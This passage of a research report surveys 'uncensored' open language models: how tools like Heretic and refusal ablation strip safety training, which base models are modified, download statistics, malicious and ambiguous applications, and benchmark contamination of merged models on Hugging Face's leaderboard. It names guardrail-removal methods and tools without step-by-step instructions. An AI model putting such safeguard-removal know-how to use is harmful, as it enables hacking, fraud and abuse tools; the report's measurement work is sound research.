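Heretic's effect on the number of producers is less clear. 10a Labs credits the tool with expanding the group from roughly 640 accounts to more than 1,055. But Heretic accounted for 54% of output in the period, or some 820 models, and its users made 4.6 models each on average. If that average counts only models made with Heretic, those models came from only about 180 users. Even if all of them were newcomers, more than half of the 415 new producers used another method or did not label their work. Heretic's users were more likely to continue, with 48.7% stopping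 after one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

Heretic was probably the main reason that output rose, while new base models had a smaller and later influence. Reporting from after the survey is consistent with continued growth. In May 2026 the public radio station WYSU (2026) said guardrail removal had become "dramatically more accessible and popular" in recent months, but that description doesn't measure output.

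### Which models people modify

Llama was the early favourite, with about half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey. In the 10a Labs data Llama's share is closer to 30%, roughly level with Qwen, while Gemma and Mistral have about 10% and 9%. Part of the difference comes from Sokhansanj's looser labelling of Llama models, and part from the dates covered. 10a Labs left out 2023, when Llama 2 was new, and included the winter of 2025–26, when Qwen was far ahead among open models generally.

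Producers often choose models small enough to fit on a good home graphics card. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the 10a Labs entries, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's survey is 8.1 billion, with about 1,750 repositories.

Lambert and Brand track derivatives of all kinds, so their data provide a baseline for judging the change in families. They follow about 1,500 prominent open models and count the derivatives that name one of these as a parent, excluding compressed copies and anything with five downloads or fewer.

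| Share of new repositories | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin, uncensored | 10a Labs | 1% (first quarter of 2024) | 43–51% (from mid-2025) |
| Chinese origin, all derivatives | Lambert and Brand | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Qwen, uncensored | Sokhansanj | 16.6% (before March 2025) | 32.1% (March to September 2025) |
| Qwen, all derivatives | Lambert and Brand | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) |
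| Gemma, uncensored | Sokhansanj | 4.2% (before March 2025) | 11.9% (March to September 2025) |
| Phi, uncensored | Sokhansanj | 3.5% (before March 2025) | 1.4% (March to September 2025) |

### Do producers follow popularity?

10a Labs argues that producers turned to Chinese models because these were widely available, not because producers preferred them. The direction of change fits this argument, since Chinese models gained among uncensored models while they gained among derivatives in general. Gemma's 11.9% share is close to the roughly 10% that Lambert and Brand give it among all derivatives.

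By early 2026, Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives but only about half of new uncensored repositories. The two shares should be similar if producers simply picked parent models in proportion to their popularity.

Differences in counting explain some of this gap. The 10a Labs series includes compressed copies, and a redistributor may copy a two-year-old Llama model today, so the shares in that series change slowly when newer models become popular. The Qwen3.5 release also made February 2026 an unusually good month for Qwen. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, which people often train for narrow tasks unrelated to refusals. A fairer baseline would include only full modified models, not adapters or copies, but neither source provides one.

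The balance between countries also depends partly on which few accounts are busiest. Huihui-ai's originals and their copies come to about 1,990 repositories. If the copies have the same 61% Chinese share as the originals, the account is responsible for roughly 1,200 of the 4,700 or so Chinese-origin repositories, about a quarter. Leaving out all of these models would lower the Chinese share of the survey from 38% to about 34%. DavidAU, another large producer, takes 69% of its parent models from Western developers. The shift towards Chinese models is still too large for one account to explain.

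Sokhansanj offers more specific reasons for each family: Qwen's documentation and range of languages, Gemma's choice of sizes, and, for Phi, safety training that may be hard to undo. The reasons for Qwen and Gemma would make a model popular with everyone, so they are largely consistent with the popularity explanation. Phi's safety training would be an exception to that explanation, but Sokhansanj did not test it, and a loss of general interest in Phi would produce the same decline. Huihui-ai has published ablated versions of at least three Phi-4 models, so producers have not given up on the family.

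Popularity therefore explains the broad trend but not the exact shares, and it explains little about what the top producers modify. An account that ablates LINAGORA's Lucie-7B or covers 72 families in under three months is modifying nearly everything available rather than choosing popular models. The redistributors, who respond to requests, then copy some of these models far more than others.

Figures from after March 2026 do not settle the matter, because Stokel-Walker's July count of tagged models has no breakdown by producer or parent family. Producers were still modifying new American and Chinese releases, however. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 includes uncensored versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, one of them a Qwen3.6 model with "heretic" in its name, and huihui-ai's Ollama catalogue has ablated versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Another Hugging Face listing from June includes the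 repository "mradermacher/Huihui-Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct-abliterated-i1-GGUF", whose name shows that it is mradermacher's copy of huihui-ai's ablated version of an Alibaba model.

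## How often are they downloaded, and where are they used?

By September 2025, Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. One ordinary chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. The average that Lin and colleagues report for their 11,598 models implies a total of about 179 million, but two fifths of that comes from seven unaltered original releases. All these figures count file requests, not users. Surveys of applications give a better idea of use, and they find a few easily installed models in a large share of the software.

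### What the counter records

Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for selected files, so its totals are not counts of people. Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as any request to the service that hosts the files. Their figures come from Hugging Face's counter, so the company's description is the better one to use.

A hobbyist who downloads the same model to a rented machine every evening for a month adds 30 downloads, while a company that downloads it once and serves 10,000 customers from its own copy adds one. Software also downloads models that nobody then uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, download a small model called OPT-125M.

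Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs to correct for part of this. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The other roughly one million models averaged about 50 downloads each.

Outsiders cannot easily make the same correction. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes request-level logs as a paid add-on for customers on one of its business plans. The surveys of uncensored models therefore rely on raw download counts.

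Some downloads are missing from the counts. Sokhansanj could not get a count for 837 repositories, 9.7% of the survey. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their models on at least one of five other platforms, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope, and Hugging Face's counter does not include downloads from those platforms. A user who records the all-time counts of popular models every day reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that some had fallen overnight. Lambert and Brand also had trouble with older data and filtered out abnormal daily spikes.

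### Who gets the 43 million downloads?

The 7,771 repositories with a known count averaged about 5,500 downloads each, which is low by the standards of popular open models. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. At that rate, they would pass Sokhansanj's all-time total in eight days. Bots and repeated requests inflate the Qwen figure, and a new release made that month unusually busy, but these factors are too small to close the gap.

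A few accounts receive most of the downloads.

| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of downloads | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 60.6% | 26.1 million |
| Next 5 | 16.2% | 7.0 million |
| Next 10 | 9.0% | 3.9 million |
| Other 1,283 | 14.2% | 6.1 million |

The top five providers account for 60.6% of downloads, according to the body of Sokhansanj's paper, but the abstract gives "over 60%" as the share of the top 5% of providers. The figure in the body is right. Five per cent of the 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 20 alone have 85.8% of downloads, so the top 65 must have at least that share. The abstract's wording is literally true but makes downloads look far less concentrated than they are. 10a Labs repeats the 5% version and also changes it from a share of downloads to a share of models.

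The largest account, mradermacher, had over 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, mostly because it had so many repositories. Its 1,593 repositories averaged about 5,800 downloads each, close to the survey average. The other 19 accounts in the top 20 averaged about 9,100 downloads per repository, and all remaining accounts averaged about 1,500 per repository.

### Do people download the compressed copies?

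Sokhansanj also counts downloads by file format, but the numbers conflict. The paper reports 2.76 million downloads for more than 4,500 GGUF repositories, while mradermacher alone, which mainly makes GGUF copies, has 9.2 million. All seven mradermacher models that Sokhansanj selected for testing have "GGUF" in their names.

Mixed time periods are a more plausible explanation for the difference than filtering. Hugging Face publishes one download count for the past month and another for all time, and the GGUF figure might come from the first while the account totals come from the second. Filtering removed too few GGUF repositories to explain the difference. Sokhansanj dropped a third of all repositories from the format analysis because their compression was unclear, but kept more than 4,500 of the at least 4,609 that contain GGUF files. If about a hundred GGUF repositories were dropped, they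 would need some 60,000 downloads each, ten times mradermacher's average, to make up the missing 6.4 million. The paper does not confirm that the time periods differ, so the 2.76 million figure is best left unused.

The conflict matters because Sokhansanj concludes that compressed models, though numerous, account for only 10.1% of downloads and are "infrastructure rather than actual usage patterns". That figure cannot be right if mradermacher's compressed copies alone account for 21.5%. The labelling method may explain the discrepancy. Sokhansanj read the level of compression from names and tags, and classed repositories without an explicit level as full precision. A name such as "Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct-abliterated-SFT-Q5_K_S-GGUF" includes the level (Q5, about five bits per weight). Mradermacher's names usually end in just "GGUF", so Sokhansanj could have classed many of its copies as full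 precision.

Data for the whole hub also suggest that people download repackaged models in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an organization that repackages other developers' models, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. This figure is more trustworthy than a raw GGUF download count because it excludes repeat downloads by the same user on the same day. However, it covers models of every kind, so it doesn't show the share for uncensored ones.

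### The model with 19 million "installs"

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that one uncensored model has had "over 19 million installs". The figure is the 19,975,745 downloads of Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unaltered base model that falls under their wide definition of "uncensored". People download a base model like this to fine-tune it, merge it, compare it with other models or test software. There is no evidence of how many downloads led to an installation.

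The same problem affects their average of 15,461 downloads per model. Across 11,598 models, that is 179.3 million downloads, and the ten most downloaded models account for 85.1 million of them. Seven of the ten are original releases by Mistral AI and by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that published the early open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The other three are the chat models Zephyr and StarChat and the role-play model Pygmalion.

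Lin and colleagues also state that 25 models passed one million downloads. The tenth most downloaded model has 2.56 million, so the 15 outside the top ten must each have between 1 million and 2.56 million. We can use this range to estimate the total downloads of the remaining models.

| Group | Models | Downloads in total | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI and EleutherAI releases in the top ten | 7 | 72.6 million | 10.4 million |
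| Zephyr, Pygmalion and StarChat | 3 | 12.5 million | 4.2 million |
| Other models above 1 million | 15 | 15–38 million | 1.0–2.6 million |
| All the rest | 11,573 | 56–79 million | 4,800–6,800 |

Without the 25 most downloaded models, the average number of downloads is therefore close to Sokhansanj's 5,500. Most models get fewer than this, because only 7.91% of those in Lin and colleagues' survey had over 10,000. A typical uncensored model probably has a few thousand downloads at most, many of them repeats.

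WizardLM-13B-Uncensored and dolphin-2.5-mixtral-8x7b, both published as uncensored, are in the top ten by "likes" (which users give by clicking a button on a model's page) but not by downloads, so each has had at most 2.56 million downloads. These are still large numbers for hobbyists' models, and a better indication of interest in uncensored models than the 19 million for Mistral's.

### Downloads of merged models

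Neither survey reports downloads of merges separately, but Longpre and colleagues do so for popular models of all kinds. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025 and paid annotators to record how each had been made. The sample contains 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads.

| Share of downloads | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
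| Merged models | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Quantized models | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Models fine-tuned by training a small set of weights | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

By 2025, quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads, about nine times the share of merged models. In a separate breakdown of derived models, not divided by year, fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models whose developers continued the original general training for 16%, and quantized models for only 4%. The quantized share is presumably lower there because the breakdown includes earlier years, when quantization was rarer.

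The 1.3% figure for merges probably understates how often people download merged weights. Longpre and colleagues told annotators to record only the methods used in the latest derivation, so a GGUF copy of a merge should count as quantized. The sample also leaves out every merge that never reached a weekly top 200. It includes image and speech models, and the paper does not give the share for language models alone.

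Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) tried to take copies into account in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*. They mapped the hub using the parent links that uploaders had recorded, and measured a model's influence by adding its descendants' downloads to its own. If the merge Nightjar from the first section's example had 100 downloads and its GGUF copy had 900, Nightjar would score 1,000. For half of the models with descendants, the descendants' downloads exceed the model's own, so an ordinary count can greatly understate how far a model has spread.

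By this measure, merged language models had on average 30% more influence than their non-merged siblings, meaning other models made from the same parent. Horwitz and colleagues do not claim that merging caused the difference. People may choose parents for a merge because those models are already good or popular. Horwitz and colleagues also do not state whether the siblings include quantized (compressed) copies. If they do, merges would score higher partly because almost nobody builds on such copies. The researchers found that 99.41% of quantized models have no descendants.

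The two findings are compatible. Merges can account for a small share of direct downloads among the hub's most popular models and still be copied and built on more often than comparable models.

### Ollama's separate count

Many people never download from Hugging Face themselves. Ollama fetches models from its own registry and counts "pulls" there. One Ollama listing shows 3.5 million pulls for dolphin3, 852,400 for dolphin-phi and 774,900 for dolphin-mixtral, all from the Dolphin family. Ollama describes the last two as uncensored but presents dolphin3 as a general-purpose model, so some of dolphin3's pulls may come from people who were not looking for an uncensored model.

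These counts also change quickly. A page for one version of Ollama's *dolphin-mixtral* shows 1.8 million pulls, more than twice the number in the listing. Neither figure is dated, but the lower one is probably older.

Refusal-ablated models have much lower download counts. Huihui-ai's ablated version of Qwen2.5 had 54,700 downloads on Ollama about a year after its last update, roughly 3% of dolphin-mixtral's 1.8 million. The 54,700 figure covers 46 variants in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On Hugging Face these variants would be spread over many repositories, so download counts from the two sites cannot simply be compared or added. It is also unclear whether Ollama counts repeat downloads by the same person.

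### Applications on GitHub

Published code can show what a model was used for, which download counts can't. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for the names of uncensored models and for words that describe applications that use them. The search found 44,705 candidates, and classification narrowed these to 1,643 that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default.

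Chatbots make up 37% of the GitHub projects, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs for processing documents another 16%. Only 92 are for erotic role-play or storytelling. Most of the projects are obscure. All the projects together have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or an average of seven each.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they are designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that requires a model without safeguards. For example, one GitHub user maintains two hacking tools built on a Dolphin model, with 201 and 25 stars. The other 1,232 applications are classed as "ambiguous" because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The report has no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarizes documents with an uncensored model would also be classed as ambiguous.

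Nobody checked the classification against human judgments, and an earlier study found a much lower share. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of the models they had identified and had two security professionals review 1,045 repositories by hand. Of the 229 applications that used an uncensored model, they judged 14 (6%) malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the others benign, locally run services.

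Part of the gap comes from what each team looked for. 10a Labs also searched for 37 terms for types of application, and it found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Whether a security tool is malicious is often a matter of judgment, since testing your own systems takes similar functions to breaking into someone else's. But security tools cannot account for the whole gap. Even if every security tool, malware generator and erotic application in the 10a Labs survey were malicious, they would total 358, so at least 53 of the 411 must be of other kinds, such as chatbots.

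The 25% is therefore best treated as one classifier's estimate of what the projects were designed for, not as the share of use that is malicious. A repository with no users counts as much as a popular one, and criminals have little reason to publish their code. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involve uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build such tools at home.

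### Web services and paid access

Lin and colleagues also looked for uncensored models behind websites. They collected 853 web applications that advertised uncensored services and confirmed that 188 offered uncensored text generation. They used settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the underlying models, but succeeded for only 65 of the 188. Of those 65, 52 used at least one open uncensored model. The true number is likely to be higher, since they could not identify the models behind the other 123.

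Of the 52 applications, 37 offer erotic role-play, 15 offer uncensored chat, 10 offer help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offer erotic storytelling; some offer more than one. The most common model was MythoMax-L2-13b, found in 18 applications, followed by lzlv_70b in 10 and dolphin-2.6-mixtral-8x7b in 6. MythoMax and lzlv are both merges of Llama 2 models. Merged models may matter more to these services than their 1.3% share of downloads suggests, although the sample is small and consists mostly of role-play sites.

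Lin and colleagues recorded which models were available in the 52 applications, but not how many messages each model answered. About four fifths of the applications offer more than one model, and 37 include ordinary safety-trained or closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a model's presence in an application does not show how much people use it there.

About 70% of the applications charge for access, by subscription or through credits spent on each request. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, has subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found that it runs compressed copies of two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". They estimate from its chat community that it has over 14,000 active users. They write that many of these users pay, though they found only 183 accounts that had mentioned buying a membership since September 2023, a figure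 they present as a lower bound. Download counts are a poor measure of this kind of commercial use, because one download of each model could be enough to serve all 14,000 users.

Venice.ai, a more conventional business, sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio. The most prominent are well-known models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also offers several uncensored ones. 10a Labs lists Venice Uncensored 1.1 at $0.20 per million input tokens (word fragments that the user sends to the model) and a role-play model at $0.50. Among the GitHub applications, 77 use either Venice's service or the Dolphin model that the company commissioned. Their developers can therefore offer an uncensored model without downloading one, and Hugging Face's counter would not record any of that use.

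Such hosting seems to be rare among mainstream providers. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Sokhansanj infers that downloads account for most use of uncensored models. This may be true of hobbyists, but a search of OpenRouter would miss services such as Muah.AI and Venice.ai, which run uncensored models themselves.

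### Why ease of installation matters more than uploads

Of the 1,643 GitHub applications, 499 (30%) use models from the Dolphin family and 109 use huihui-ai's models. Dolphin leads even though huihui-ai's original models and their copies outnumber the repositories of Dolphin's creator on Hugging Face. 10a Labs attributes the lead mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's default registry, from which developers can install it with a single command. The installation instructions of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

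To use a model from Hugging Face, a person has to choose a repository, format and compression level, then find software that runs the file. Ollama has defaults for most of these choices. The basic command for huihui-ai's Qwen2.5 downloads a 4.7 GB version with 7 billion parameters, though the available versions range from 398 MB to 47 GB. Similar one-line commands connect the model to coding agents such as Codex and OpenCode. A developer can also put the basic command in an application's instructions, so that everyone who follows them installs the same model.

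The timing also supports this explanation. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the surge in uploads that followed Heretic's release, so that surge cannot have started the acceleration. 10a Labs links the growth to improvements in Ollama's registry.

The evidence is stronger on which models developers choose than on why the number of applications grew. 10a Labs did not track applications that use ordinary local models. If their number grew just as fast, a general rise in AI programming would explain the increase without any special role for Ollama. Those applications might also mention Ollama just as often. Developers have also had more time to build on Dolphin, since its early versions date from 2023.

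Huihui-ai's models are used in far fewer applications than Dolphin, but those applications have 4,264 stars, 37% of the total for all 1,643 applications. They average 39 stars each, compared with about five for the rest. 10a Labs suggests that developers favour huihui-ai's models for more visible projects, particularly Chinese-language chat applications. However, a few successful projects could account for the high average, and stars measure attention rather than use.

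If installation is the main hurdle, most of the new models made with Heretic will have few users until someone adds them to a convenient registry or hosts them as a service. Venice.ai already sells access to at least one of them, GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic, an ablated version of a Chinese model.

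## Did merged models dominate open leaderboards, and did they deserve to?

Merged models took many of the top places on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard from late 2023, especially among models with about 7 billion parameters, though no published count gives their share. They only partly deserved those places. In controlled tests, merging raises benchmark scores by about one to three points at best, but by May 2024 the three leading 7B models were scoring more than ten points higher on several benchmarks than expected from their results on similar tests.

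### An open competition

The leaderboard started in the summer of 2023 and quickly became the standard ranking for open language models, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with its lead maintainer, Clémentine Fourrier. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that the board had more than 2 million visitors in ten months, and that about 300,000 people a month used it and contributed submissions or comments. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested every submission with the same public software.

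*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), the paper that introduced the merging method DARE, lists the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| ARC | answer multiple-choice science questions |
| HellaSwag | pick the most sensible continuation of a passage |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects |
| TruthfulQA | avoid repeating common falsehoods |
| Winogrande | work out whom or what an ambiguous word refers to |
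| GSM8K | solve school mathematics problems |

The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their six scores. A 12-point gain on GSM8K alone therefore raised a model's average by two points, which could move it up many places on a crowded board. The questions and answers were public, so they could end up in training data by accident or on purpose.

### Merges reach the top

Merging suited leaderboard competition because it takes little compute. One person could make a series of merged models, submit them all, and use the best as parents for the next round.

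Around December 2023, the user ajibawa-2023 asked Hugging Face to put merged models on a separate leaderboard (*Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*). ajibawa-2023 complained that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, and soon afterwards someone else merged it with others and took the top spot. Phil337, a hobbyist who tests models, described contributors who released versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point. In Phil337's tests, these models did worse than before, especially at storytelling.

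Many of these entries were more than simple merges. Another participant, brucethemoose, noted that people often merged models and then trained the result with DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Others merged the tuned models again.

The evidence that merges dominated comes from users' impressions. One user who looked through the best 7B models around January 2024 concluded that most were merges of contaminated models. In a later thread, Phil337 wrote that "100s" of Mistral 7B merges ranked above the much larger Mixtral and Yi-34B. If that meant 500, they would make up about 7% of the roughly 7,260 entries in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. Merges could therefore hold many of the top places while being a small minority of all entries.

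Even a careful count would have depended on uploaders to declare their merges, and many did not.

### Tags, filters and flags

Fourrier turned down the request for a separate board because some merges were high quality. Instead, davanstrien of Hugging Face began adding a "merge" tag to models on the hub, and the leaderboard gained a column showing it. Phil337 predicted that a voluntary tag without a filter would make little difference.

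Hugging Face soon hid tagged merges by default, and visitors had to click "Show merges" to see them. This gave uploaders a reason to leave the tag off. Around January 2024, a volunteer, adamo1139, began looking for untagged merges with Fourrier and explained the rules in *Flagging models with incorrect tags*. A merge that was later fine-tuned still counted as a merge, even if someone else had done the merging. "Moerges" combine several models as separate experts within one larger model. They also counted as merges if any of the experts was a merge.

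adamo1139's first list had 13 models. Nine of them appear to be merges that someone had trained further, which made them harder to recognize. For example, neuronovo-7B-v0.3 was a fine-tuned version of neuronovo-7B-v0.2, which was a fine-tuned version of MistralTrix-v1, which in turn came from a merge of two other models. A visitor who checked only the immediate parent would have found no merge.

Some of the flagged models were not merges, including SUS-Chat-34B, which its makers had fine-tuned directly from Yi-34B, and Mistral AI's official Mixtral Instruct. At first the leaderboard had no function for removing a mistaken flag. Many real merges also went unflagged. When one user filtered the board to show only "pretrained" models (those neither fine-tuned nor merged), untagged models dominated the results, and most of the examples the user listed were moerges.

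Some uploaders responded by disclosing less. adamo1139 pointed to WestSeverus-7B-DPO, whose model card was the empty default, and to WestLake-7B-v2, whose maker called the training data proprietary. Hugging Face had begun to require a licence tag and a model card of a certain length, but Fourrier knew of no good way to make people name parent models or datasets, a gap that affects the whole hub.

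In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* (gate369), the maker of several merges that had reached first place objected that the default settings grouped merges with flagged and deleted models. The maintainers replied that lineage was the root problem. An ordinary fine-tuned Llama model has two sets of data to consider, the original training data and the fine-tuning data. The board now contained "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", whose data nobody could reconstruct. Such models were easy to contaminate by accident, and after a few rounds of merging and tuning, good scores often did not mean good performance in use.

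The objection has some merit, because the default hid every honestly tagged merge, regardless of quality, while untagged ones stayed visible. But the maintainers had few alternatives. Fourrier wrote that they could not check everything by hand, and said on another Hugging Face thread that work on contamination was on hold while the team released a set of evaluation tools.

### How contamination may pass to descendants

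The best-documented case began with una-cybertron-7b-v2, a model by the user fblgit. Hugging Face had flagged version 3 for contamination, but version 2, which shared a dataset with it, was never flagged. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, posted around January 2024, the user rishiraj described how version 2 became an ancestor of the popular Marcoroni-7B-v3. Other participants traced the lineage further, and *Language Models are Super Mario* adds the last two steps.

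| Model | Made from |
|---|---|
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | merge that includes una-cybertron-7b-v2 |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, with DPO |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoro14-7B-slerp |
| Beagle14-7B | merge of distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp and UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Beagle14-7B |
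| supermario_v1 | merge of NeuralBeagle14-7B and Turdus |

The suspicion about Marcoroni concerned GSM8K. By the time rishiraj wrote, Marcoroni's makers had deleted it from the hub, but its descendants were still on the leaderboard. Deleting a model does not remove its weights from models that people have already merged it into. Fourrier explained that the team did not usually flag deleted models, since they no longer appeared in the ranking. A visitor who looked up the parents of Marcoro14 would therefore have found a missing page and no warning.

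Marcoroni had many other descendants. Five of the 13 untagged merges on adamo1139's list trace back to it by name. One is Turdus, a parent of supermario_v1, which therefore inherited from Marcoroni through both parents. The DARE researchers had built one of their demonstration models entirely from this family, which shows how easily suspect weights could pass into academic work.

Nobody in these threads proved that Marcoroni was contaminated or measured how much contamination reached its descendants. HDiffusion, another participant, warned rishiraj against accusing models that Hugging Face had not flagged. A merged model also doesn't necessarily inherit its parents' contamination. If each merge in the table down to Beagle14 had mixed its parents evenly, una-cybertron's direct share of Beagle14 would be at most one eighth, which could be too little to preserve memorized answers. But people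 chose parents by their leaderboard scores, so the merges that kept the most benefit from contamination were the most likely to be merged again.

Maxime Labonne (mlabonne), who made Beagle14 and NeuralBeagle14, accepted the criticism, proposed flagging all such models, including Labonne's own, and began to rebuild from parents Labonne considered cleaner. fblgit called the campaign a witch hunt and argued that having seen some GSM8K questions could not explain a two-point gain on ARC, a different test, so the models must have improved in general. This would be a good argument if GSM8K were the only contaminated benchmark, but participants also reported problems with TruthfulQA and a widely used preference dataset, which could have affected several scores at once.

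### How much of a lead can luck produce?

A model can top a leaderboard by chance, without contamination or any real advantage. Suppose 1,000 people each submit an equally good model, and each score varies randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. That figure is realistic because a model that answers 75% of a 1,300-question test correctly has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and averaging six such tests reduces this to about 0.5.

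The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead of the winner is therefore

3.24 × 0.5 = 1.6 points,

although the winner is no better than the rest. With 100 models the expected lead would be about 1.25 points, and with 10 it would be about 0.8. On a new set of questions, the winner would be expected to lose the whole lead.

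Merges of the same few models tend to get the same questions right, so their scores are not independent. If three quarters of the variance in the scores is common to all the models, only the remaining quarter can separate them. The relevant standard deviation is then 0.25 points instead of 0.5, and the expected lead falls to 0.8 points.

Repeated merging can have the opposite effect. The leaderboard used the same questions every time, so a model that happened to answer some of them correctly would do so again if Hugging Face retested it. Someone who merges two high-scoring models may preserve the lucky answers of both, then pick the luckiest of the resulting models. Over several rounds, this could raise scores more than a single round of selection would, even if nobody trains on the test questions.

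To Phil337, merges that scored around 76 seemed no better in use than a fine-tuned 7B model that scored 66.7. One round of selection cannot explain a gap of nine points. If Phil337's impression was right, most of the gap must have come from contamination, repeated selection or training that suited these particular tests.

### What ConStat found

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) offers a way to measure such gaps. Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data for test questions, because developers seldom publish it. ConStat estimates how far a model's benchmark score exceeds what its score on a similar test would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues call any such excess contamination, whatever its cause, so their definition is wider than the usual one and includes the selection effects described above.

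The method needs a second test, called the reference benchmark, and a set of other models for comparison. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from reputable developers, such as Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added one that guesses at random. All of them take both tests. A curve fitted to their results then converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original:

excess = S(M) − H(R(M))

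Here S(M) is the score of model M on the original benchmark, R(M) is its score on the reference benchmark, and H is the fitted curve. In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark. Models at that level normally get 37% on the original, which is harder, but this one gets 72%, an excess of 72 − 37 = 35 points. To test whether chance could explain the excess, ConStat repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the comparison models.

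The meaning of the excess depends on the reference benchmark. If the reference rewords the same questions, an excess suggests the model memorized the exact text. If it contains new questions of the same kind, an excess suggests the model learned the original benchmark's particular questions. If it is a different benchmark for the same skill, the excess may only mean that the model suits one test better than the other. Dekoninck and colleagues regard this last kind of excess as by far the least serious.

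ConStat was tested on models deliberately trained on test questions. It detected 98% of them when it used new questions of the same kind, while the best earlier method detected 71%. Its estimates of the excess also closely matched the true values.

Dekoninck and colleagues then examined the top three 7B models on the leaderboard as of 4 May 2024. The table shows the estimated excess in percentage points. Its last row is the highest significant value they report for any other published model.

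| Model | ARC, against another benchmark | HellaSwag, against another benchmark | GSM8K, against another benchmark | GSM8K, against new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment26-7B | 22.4 | 13.1 | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistroll-7b-v2.2 | 22.2 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 7.3 |
| Multi_verse_model | 22.1 | 12.1 | 29.8 | 7.2 |
| Highest for any other model | 12.6 | 11.4 | 48.8 | 8.3 |

Experiment26-7B scored 72.4% on ARC, but its performance on another set of science questions predicts only about 50%. This gap is nearly twice the largest that Dekoninck and colleagues found elsewhere.

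The GSM8K figures are weaker evidence against the three leaders than they appear. MathQA, the reference benchmark, requires the model to pick an answer at once, while GSM8K lets it work through the problem in writing. Small models that have learned to reason step by step therefore do much better on GSM8K. Several models from established developers also have a larger excess than the three leaders.

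The excess of 7 to 8 points against new GSM8K questions is harder to dismiss, because those questions have the same form as the originals. But Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model from which many of the leaderboard's merges descend, also has an excess of 8.3 points (last row). If the three leaders descend from it too, they may have inherited some of their excess from Mistral AI's training rather than from hobbyists' changes. None of the three had a significant excess when the questions were only reworded, so there is no strong sign that they had memorized exact text.

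The three models are also probably closely related, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would. Experiment26-7B and Mistroll-7b-v2.2 have identical scores on GSM8K (74.53%) and HellaSwag (88.60%), and the third model's scores are within 0.15 points of theirs.

Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that the excess could come from selection among thousands of submissions, made worse by the habit of choosing merge settings by benchmark score. They do not say that the three models are merges, and their test cannot distinguish selection from training on test questions. Either way, these scores overstated how well the leading models would do on similar tasks.

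### Does merging improve models at all?

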